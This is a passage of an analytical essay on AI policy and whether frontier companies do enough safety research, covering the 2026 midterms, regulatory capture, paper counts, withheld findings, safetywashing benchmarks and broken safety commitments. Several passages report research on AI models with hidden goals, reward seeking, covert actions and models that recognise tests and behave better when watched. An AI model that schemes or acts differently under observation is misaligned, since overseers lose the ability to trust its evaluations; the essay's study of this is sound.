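The administration has also created new bodies. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. In November the Justice Department set up a task force against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task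 Force* (2026). The task force does not seem to be responsible for checking whether developers are careful enough.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands.

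The result of the 2026 midterms somewhat supports the idea that elections check a government's AI policy. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column by the journalist Casey Newton, who thinks discontent with the administration's support for big technology companies helped the Democrats. He adds that political committees backing the AI industry got almost nothing for their spending. In an exit poll cited in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

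But voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Many of those measures concerned data centres, which voters banned or restricted in at least 38 places. Stopping a data centre may protect a town's electricity and water, but the company can build it somewhere else and train the same model.

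From January, Democrats will be able to hold hearings and demand documents. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Congress is also much less likely to override state AI laws, so California's and New York's will probably remain in force.

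Passing a federal law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to pass most bills, and eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

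Trump has since written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk. Hashim nevertheless predicts that Congress will pass a bill on frontier models in the first months of 2027, and thinks Trump might even sign it. Newton is more cautious, recalling that after 2016 Congress debated social media for years without passing meaningful regulation and left the matter mostly to judges and juries.

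### Who gains from safety rules

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or when rules favour established firms. Sacks makes this charge against Amodei's plan for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the plan's power to block training as close to a "license to train".

In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, Sacks objects that large companies can absorb the plan's fixed costs but small ones can't. Anthropic's annual revenue is about $35 billion, based on the earlier figures for its staff and revenue per employee. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.14% of its revenue on it, while a company with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half.

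This is a problem only if the small company has to comply. A law that covered only models near the frontier would exempt most start-ups, because training such a model already costs far more than $50 million. Sacks is most worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, since people can download some of them and remove their safeguards. A law that exempted small models would not address that risk, but covering them would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

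Other critics are suspicious of the timing. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, many of them cheap and Chinese, are about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, thinks the American companies have real safety concerns but also "some commercial anxiety". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a slowdown could preserve its lead.

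Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he doesn't want them to form a "safety cartel", in which rivals would agree among themselves what counts as safe and who may compete. He wants public rules instead, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires makers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents. Sacks is also suspicious of the companies, but his suspicion leads him to want less government.

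Capture can also lead to too little regulation. A company that profits from having no rules has as much reason to lobby as one that profits from strict rules. Von Thun argues that economic power readily becomes political influence under the Trump administration. We don't know how much the companies influenced the replacement of mandatory testing with voluntary review in 2026, but several were pleased with the outcome.

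A proposal can be self-interested and still be right. A manufacturer of fire doors would gain from a law requiring them, but buildings might still need them. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Gavin Baker, a technology investor who opposes putting a few people in control of AI, said Amodei was surely sincere even though his proposals "would be good for his business".

A more useful question is how much each part of the plan would burden Anthropic. Mandatory tests would add little, because it already runs many of them, so we should examine closely whether they would do more to keep out competitors than to improve safety. A power to block training would affect the leading companies first. Parekh adds that Amodei doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, and a company that only wanted to protect itself would probably have asked for that. The limits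 on the pace of development are harder to judge, since they would delay Anthropic's revenue but also make it harder for rivals to overtake it.

### If the state built the models

A state laboratory could refuse to release a dangerous model without disappointing investors. If it replaced the competing companies, it would also end the race between them, though not a race with other countries. But it would worsen several of the problems with government motives.

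First, the government would be regulating itself. Konisky and Teodoro describe how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, fought environmental laws to build the Tellico Dam. It lost a series of court decisions and then got an exemption from Congress. A laboratory that the president considered essential to national defence could expect at least as much help. It would probably also be secret, so journalists and independent evaluators would know even less about its safety work than they do about OpenAI's.

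The second danger is that a small group could use the models to take or keep power. A leader who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do much of their work, the leader would need far fewer people. Elections and court rulings restrain a government only because people carry them out, so the checks that make government preferable to a company could stop working when a leader tries to defy them.

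A company far ahead of its rivals could pose a similar threat, but a government could still send in inspectors or seize its computers. With a state laboratory, the government that controls the army and the police would also control the most capable models.

Testing models and making rules carry less of this danger, because the government doesn't need to own a powerful model to do either. But a government could still abuse the power to block training, for example to punish a company whose leaders had criticised the president. According to Parekh, Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secretive. His company's models were suspended in June and restored after private negotiations, without such a process.

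## What companies' safety research covers and leaves out

Governments have a gap in safety research to fill only if companies leave one. So far, the case for the first premise, that profit makes companies do too little safety work or the wrong kind, has rested on economic reasoning and evidence from other industries. Frontier companies publish some of their research, so we can also look at which dangers they study. A company's interests could distort its research through its choice of topics, but they could also lead it to withhold unwelcome findings or design tests that its models are sure to pass.

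### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included technical research that could make an AI system less likely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident, provided that one of the companies put the paper on its website or employed its first author. They found 80 papers and used the titles and abstracts to put each in the category that fitted it best.

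| Topic | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including on tasks that people find hard to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Work out what is happening inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
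| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to gather resources and influence | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make a model report accurately what it believes | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Invent a different kind of AI that is safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Deliberately build a misbehaving model in order to study it | 1 | 1% |
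| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limit the damage a model could do even if it has harmful goals | 0 | 0% |

The first four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, and the last five have only five papers between them.

The zeros are only weak evidence that the companies neglected these areas. Google DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, but the search missed it, partly because its title contained none of the search terms. The company also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. Control was new in 2024, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper by anyone that explicitly took that approach, so the companies were not unusual in having none.

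### Which topics suit a company

Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives a company might have to work on each topic. The research could improve its reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. They gave no numerical scores, but all three incentives are strong for research on human feedback and weak for research on power-seeking.

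The main technique in human feedback research is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question by writing more questions. To fix this, a company shows people several answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model until it produces answers that the second one rates highly. The technique began as safety research, but it also turns a text predictor into an assistant that people will pay for. It protects the company's reputation because the assistant insults fewer users, and it helps with regulation because the assistant is less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes.

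Some research in this category is less profitable. Debate, for example, is a proposal to have two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments while a person judges. It might help people supervise AI on problems they can't solve themselves, but it needs years of further work, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that pay off sooner. We can't tell from the 39% how much went to each kind of research.

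Research on restraining power-seeking can make a product worse. An AI system that manages a supply chain, for example, has to make complex plans and pursue its goal persistently, and it could probably do better if it controlled more money and warehouses. A model trained to leave these alone might be less useful to the business paying for it. The company would also gain little in reputation, because most of the danger comes from future systems that customers haven't used. Regulation gives companies only a weak incentive, since acquiring money and influence is usually legal and a rule against it would be hard to write. Liability for serious accidents might be a stronger incentive.

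Companies have incentives not to research some topics at all. A company that builds a deceptive model to study deception may alarm the public and give legislators a reason to act. It also creates a record that it knew of the danger. Under the negligence rule that Shavell analysed, that record could help a victim show that the company failed to take due care.

The incentives don't explain everything, however. Interpretability does little for a company's reputation with customers, yet it came second. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason. They had left employees' values out of their analysis, partly because companies may become more profit-driven as more money is at stake. If they are right about Anthropic, the people who run a company can strongly influence what it studies, at least while they stay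 in charge.

### How the predictions turned out

Based on the incentives, Delaney and colleagues tentatively predicted that three topics with few papers would remain unattractive to companies: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Two years later, the first two predictions look wrong, or at least too strong.

They doubted that companies would take up multi-agent safety because blame is hard to assign. If one company's trading agent and another's pricing agent together cause a market crash, neither developer is clearly responsible. But they also noticed that companies were starting to build agents, which would have to work safely with other agents, and this seems to have mattered more. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues published *Virtual Agent Economies* in September 2025. It discusses how to design markets in which AI agents trade with one another, including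 how to share resources fairly and hold agents accountable. In December they followed it with *Distributional AGI Safety*, written entirely at Google DeepMind, which argues that human-level AI might first appear in groups of less capable agents with complementary skills, so testing each agent separately could miss it. The paper proposes confining such groups to controlled markets, with auditing and a record of each agent's reputation.

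The company also began paying others to do this research. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million, shared with several partners, including the British government's research agency ARIA. The announcement acknowledged that most safety evaluations still look at models in isolation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* explains that the partners expect market forces to deal with some of the problems, and that the fund is for the rest. The fund is not large by the industry's standards, since Anthropic's cloud contracts cost at least $45 billion a year, or about $10 million every two hours.

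The profit motive did not stop Google DeepMind from studying multi-agent safety, but it may have affected when the company started. This research grew as agents became products, and a funder with no product to sell could have begun it sooner.

The prediction about model organisms failed in a different way. Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the approach, might continue the work against its own interests, and it did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams of researchers to identify it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could use the model but not see its internal workings or training data, did not.

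Anthropic later published a replication of that model, which *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites. That paper also cites *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which OpenAI researchers studied why a model given bad examples in one narrow area starts to misbehave in others. Anthropic published *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* in August 2026. The approach also has critics. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites the August work alongside a June essay called *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*. An obvious worry is that a model trained to misbehave may not resemble one that began misbehaving by accident.

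None of this research directly improves a product, and it could embarrass the companies that publish it. They may value it for its own sake, or it may help them recruit, as Amodei's account of the Race to the Top would suggest. Either explanation weakens the claim that a profit-seeking company will avoid such topics, but gives the public little assurance that the work will continue under new managers or when money is short.

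Only the prediction that companies would do little research on safety by design seems to have held. Companies earn their money from the current way of building AI and have little reason to look for a replacement that might be less capable, at least at first. The best-known efforts are outside these companies, and include Bengio's nonprofit LawZero and a £59 million programme at ARIA. But it's not clear that companies are wrong to stay away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that long championed one branch of this research, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

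Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to do somewhat more work on several other topics, including power-seeking if models began to show it. This fits two later OpenAI-related examples cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The second was a joint project with Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, that trained models to reason about a set of rules against acting covertly. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. By then OpenAI had a business reason to do this work, because a model that deceives its users is a commercial problem.

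### Companies and universities compared

Delaney and colleagues looked only at companies, so their count can't show whether researchers without a profit motive would have chosen differently. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared companies with universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With help from an AI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

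Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The category is broad and includes privacy and bias as well as catastrophic risks, but there is no sign here that companies devote an unusually small share of their papers to safety.

Strauss and colleagues are more worried about what happens once people start using AI products. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Among all the papers on generative AI, not just the safety papers, only 4% of the companies' and 6% of the universities' contained any of these words.

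The gap is small. After adjusting for papers with authors from several institutions, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers covered these areas, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578. At the universities' rate, the five companies together would have published about 93 such papers, or 26 more in just over five years.

The totals hide some larger differences, which appear when we divide the number of papers in each area by each group's total output:

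| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
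| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies wrote about accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, at twice the rate universities did, but about misinformation at only about a third of the universities' rate. We would expect this from the usefulness incentive, since customers complain when a model makes things up, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't customers. Excluding accuracy papers, the companies' share drops to about 3% and the universities' to a little over 5%. However, a handful of papers could change any of these company figures substantially.

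The keywords are also crude. Strauss and colleagues classed only about a quarter of the medical papers and a fifth of the financial ones as safety research. The rest may just apply AI to medicine or finance. The table would also omit a careful study of a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers if its abstract used none of the keywords.

Universities have no shareholders, yet they neglect these areas almost as much. One explanation in the paper is that they can't get the data. Companies hold the records of how people use their products and what goes wrong, while outsiders have only press reports and the few chat logs that become public. If so, more money for university research won't help much unless companies also give researchers access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

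Strauss and colleagues also blame ideology, arguing that worry about human extinction has led researchers, first at companies and later at universities, to study the model itself and pay less attention to the products built from it. This explanation has little to do with profit. People who think extinction is a serious possibility would reply that this is the right priority, and that a hundred more papers on misinformation would distort the field. Counting papers therefore can't settle whether companies do the wrong kind of safety work, because the answer depends partly on which harms matter most.

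### What paper counts cannot show

Counting papers gives a month's work by two people the same weight as a year's work by twenty. The count shows how research is divided between topics, but not how much money, staff or computing power companies put into safety overall. That is a serious limitation, because the first half of the premise is that companies do *too little*. All 80 papers could be excellent and well chosen even if the total effort were a tenth of what the public needed.

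It also doesn't show what the right division would be. A topic may have few papers because companies see no profit in it, or because good researchers think it is a dead end. Delaney and colleagues say they did not judge how promising each topic was.

Much of companies' safety work never becomes a paper. Companies may do more robustness research than the ten papers cover, because publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents that accompany new models, where companies report many of their safety tests.

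### Findings that stay inside the company

A company might study a danger thoroughly and then say nothing about what it found. This is harder to detect than a neglected topic because outsiders don't know what is missing. Most of the evidence comes from employees who talk to journalists.

In April 2025 the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), they described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocks some papers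 entirely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

Most of these rules seem to have been meant to stop rivals from copying Google's methods, an ordinary commercial reason. More worryingly, Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Either kind of finding could have helped customers choose a model.

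Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. Secrecy may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less.

Google has also been slow to release test results. In spring 2025 it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release. Fortune reported that British lawmakers later complained that the card had no substantive detail about tests by outsiders, and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part.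 The tests may have been thorough, but until the card came out, people were using the model without published results.

The best-documented complaint about OpenAI concerns its economic research rather than its safety research. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, such as lost jobs. They also said that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that one of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the company's chief economist reports to the executive in charge of global affairs,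 whose job includes managing OpenAI's public image.

OpenAI responded that it had only widened the team's scope, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. In June 2026 it also launched a programme for outside economists to study AI's effects, which OpenAI (2026) describes as support for rigorous research. OpenAI selects the researchers, so the programme doesn't fully answer the complaint, but inviting them in would be risky for a company determined to hide bad news.

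It is unclear whether safety researchers at OpenAI face the same pressure. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, said when he left in 2024 that the constraints on publishing had "become too much". He said so many people examined the company's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. A large charity or a government department might worry just as much about its reputation.

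Companies give away some safety work they could have kept private. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for auditing models, as open-source software that anyone, including its rivals, can use for free. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a study of how to predict a model's misbehaviour from its training data, cites Petri and received funding from OpenAI. The theory of public goods predicts that companies will share less than would be best for everyone. These examples are consistent with that prediction, but they rule out the stronger claim that companies share nothing of value.

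### Tests that are easy to pass

Even published results mean little if the test was too easy. Delaney and colleagues argue that companies have a reason to develop their own safety evaluations, because regulators may adopt tests that already exist. This can be harmless, since the company knows technical details that outsiders don't, but it could also produce tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass.

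Paying an outside firm to write the tests only partly solves the problem. A company can choose its evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason not to be too strict. Delaney and colleagues compare this to accounting, where some auditors have been too lenient with the companies that pay them. They see this as a reason for governments and charities to support work on evaluations, however much the companies do. The argument is sensible, but they give no example of an AI company that weakened a test.

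There is better evidence that many safety tests measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models score higher on safety benchmarks because they are safer or just because they are more capable. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks used to compare models.

They first ran a large number of models on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined each model's results into one capability score. Then they ran the same models on safety benchmarks and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

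ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give a correlation (ρ, or rho) of 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. On one safety test they rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. Only the last two have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. On another test they rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, so Σd² is 26 and ρ is −0.3. A company could expect to improve its score on the first test, but not the second, by building a more capable model without doing any safety research.

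Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general capability. These include TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Scores on other benchmarks depended less on capability, including some measures of bias and of resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. More capable models tended to look more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

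A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with models' general capabilities. More capable models may really be more truthful, which benefits everyone who uses them. The problem arises when a company credits the improvement to its safety work, or when a funder pays for safety research that would have happened anyway as part of building a better product. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

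Profit isn't the main cause of the confusion, though. University researchers designed many of these benchmarks, including most of TruthfulQA, and presumably believed they were measuring safety. A government that wrote its own tests could make the same mistake, but it would have less reason to keep using a test after learning that it was too easy.

Newer models are also harder to test because they sometimes recognise tests and behave better during them. OpenAI and Apollo Research found this in their joint project on covert behaviour, so part of the drop from 13% to 0.4% may reflect better recognition of tests. To their credit, the researchers reported this themselves, although it made their result less impressive.

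### How medicine measures a sponsor's influence

Medical researchers have studied similar problems for decades, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. They collect a large number of trials, sort them by who paid, and compare how often the results in each group favour the sponsor's product.

*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with independent ones. It is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, and it drew on 75 papers, each comparing a set of studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones to find the same.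 The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

Lundh and colleagues found no sign that the bias came from sloppy research. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias must come from something the checks don't cover. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, or run several trials and publish only the best. Some of the difference may also be innocent, if companies tend to pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising.

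An auditor who confirms that an AI company ran its tests correctly could still miss bias in which tests the company chose to run and which results it released.

Nobody has yet been able to measure a sponsor's influence in AI safety in the same way. That would take many tests of the same models on the same questions by both developers and independent groups, and there are too few independent tests. Companies also replace their models every few months and often use private tests that outsiders can't repeat. Independent evaluators need the company's permission for deeper access, and sometimes to publish what they find.

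Medicine also makes unreported results easier to detect. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless its researchers registered it publicly before enrolling patients, so anyone can look up which registered trials never reported a result. AI companies have no such register. A company could run a hundred safety tests and publish the ten most flattering without outsiders knowing that the other ninety existed.

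## Whether company safety commitments hold when they are costly

The argument's second premise is that companies' self-governance does not correct the effect of the profit motive on their safety work. Self-governance consists largely of promises. Since 2023, AI companies have promised to give computing power to safety researchers, to protect their models from theft and to stop training a model if it becomes too dangerous. Some of these promises have since become expensive to keep, so we can check whether the companies kept them.

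### What counts as evidence

A company that promises to pause gives up nothing until a model is dangerous enough to trigger the pause. A kept commitment is therefore good evidence of self-governance only if the company gave something up to keep it, no outside force required it, and outsiders could check. A company that gave up nothing might have done the same thing without the commitment. If a court or regulator required the action, it shows that the law worked, and if nobody could check, the only evidence is the company's own claim.

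Outside force varies in strength. A court order is stronger than angry newspaper coverage, and Huang would say that public pressure is how self-governance is supposed to work. But a company that holds back only while people are angry will probably stop holding back when they lose interest, so it matters what prompted each decision.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a launch that Anthropic delayed over a safety concern. In February 2025 members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he delayed the launch, a decision he called painful. After nearly a week of tests, the team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared, and the company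 released it. The delay had some commercial cost and no law required it, but it was short, and the public knows about it only because people at Anthropic talked to a journalist.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Keeping this promise meant giving the team computing power that product teams also wanted.

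The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% of computing power it had promised and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups, which explains why the team closed but not why it had lacked computing power.

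In OpenAI's defence, the promise was vague, and the four years were not up. OpenAI had not said whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it near the end. But the promise was becoming easier to keep. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of its total three years later.

OpenAI published no figures that outsiders could use to track its progress on the promise. The shortfall became public because employees left and talked about it. A company with happier or more discreet employees could have broken the same promise unnoticed.

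### The White House commitments of 2023

Also in July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on whether they had kept their commitments.

The study divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored each company 1 or 0 on each one. A company got a 1 only if its own public documents, released by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, then settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

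| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. The differences between commitments are more informative:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
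| Marking AI-made images and sound so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting them, but all 16 had reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues point out the market clearly rewards. The score for marking images and sound is high partly because half the companies made no models that produce either. The other half averaged 84%.

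A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might guard its weights carefully but prefer not to describe how. This is only a partial excuse, because at least one company gave public evidence for each of the three indicators on weights.

In other ways the scoring was generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its services prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. A high score may also reflect what a company would have done without making commitments to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' ordinary business practices probably fitted the commitments better than later signatories' did.

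The government had not set up a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues want companies to publish a report six months after making a promise, saying what they did to keep it and what they would not have done without it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. In it, the company promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary safeguards were already in place. This promise was much more demanding than anything in the White House commitments.

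Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. *The Voluntary Brake*, a newsletter essay, explains that Anthropic replaced it with published safety plans, regular risk reports, and commitments that depend more on what rival companies do. Anthropic argued that if a careful company pauses while less careful ones continue, the companies with weaker protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

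This argument is reasonable because, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster, so a careful team does not make anyone safer by losing. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. A promise that lapses when competitors press ahead is also least likely to hold in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

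Anthropic had already dropped a smaller commitment. Its framework sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. In 2023 the company committed to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, so that it would know the next danger signs in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having published everything it had promised about ASL-4.

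An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy specified which capabilities would require ASL-4. That policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests that were part of the original promise. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF linked from its list of versions, where few people would have looked.

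### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently.

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, on a scale where an A is 4 points, a C is 2 and an F is 0. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

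| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Preparation for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers also found that the frameworks rarely specify who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

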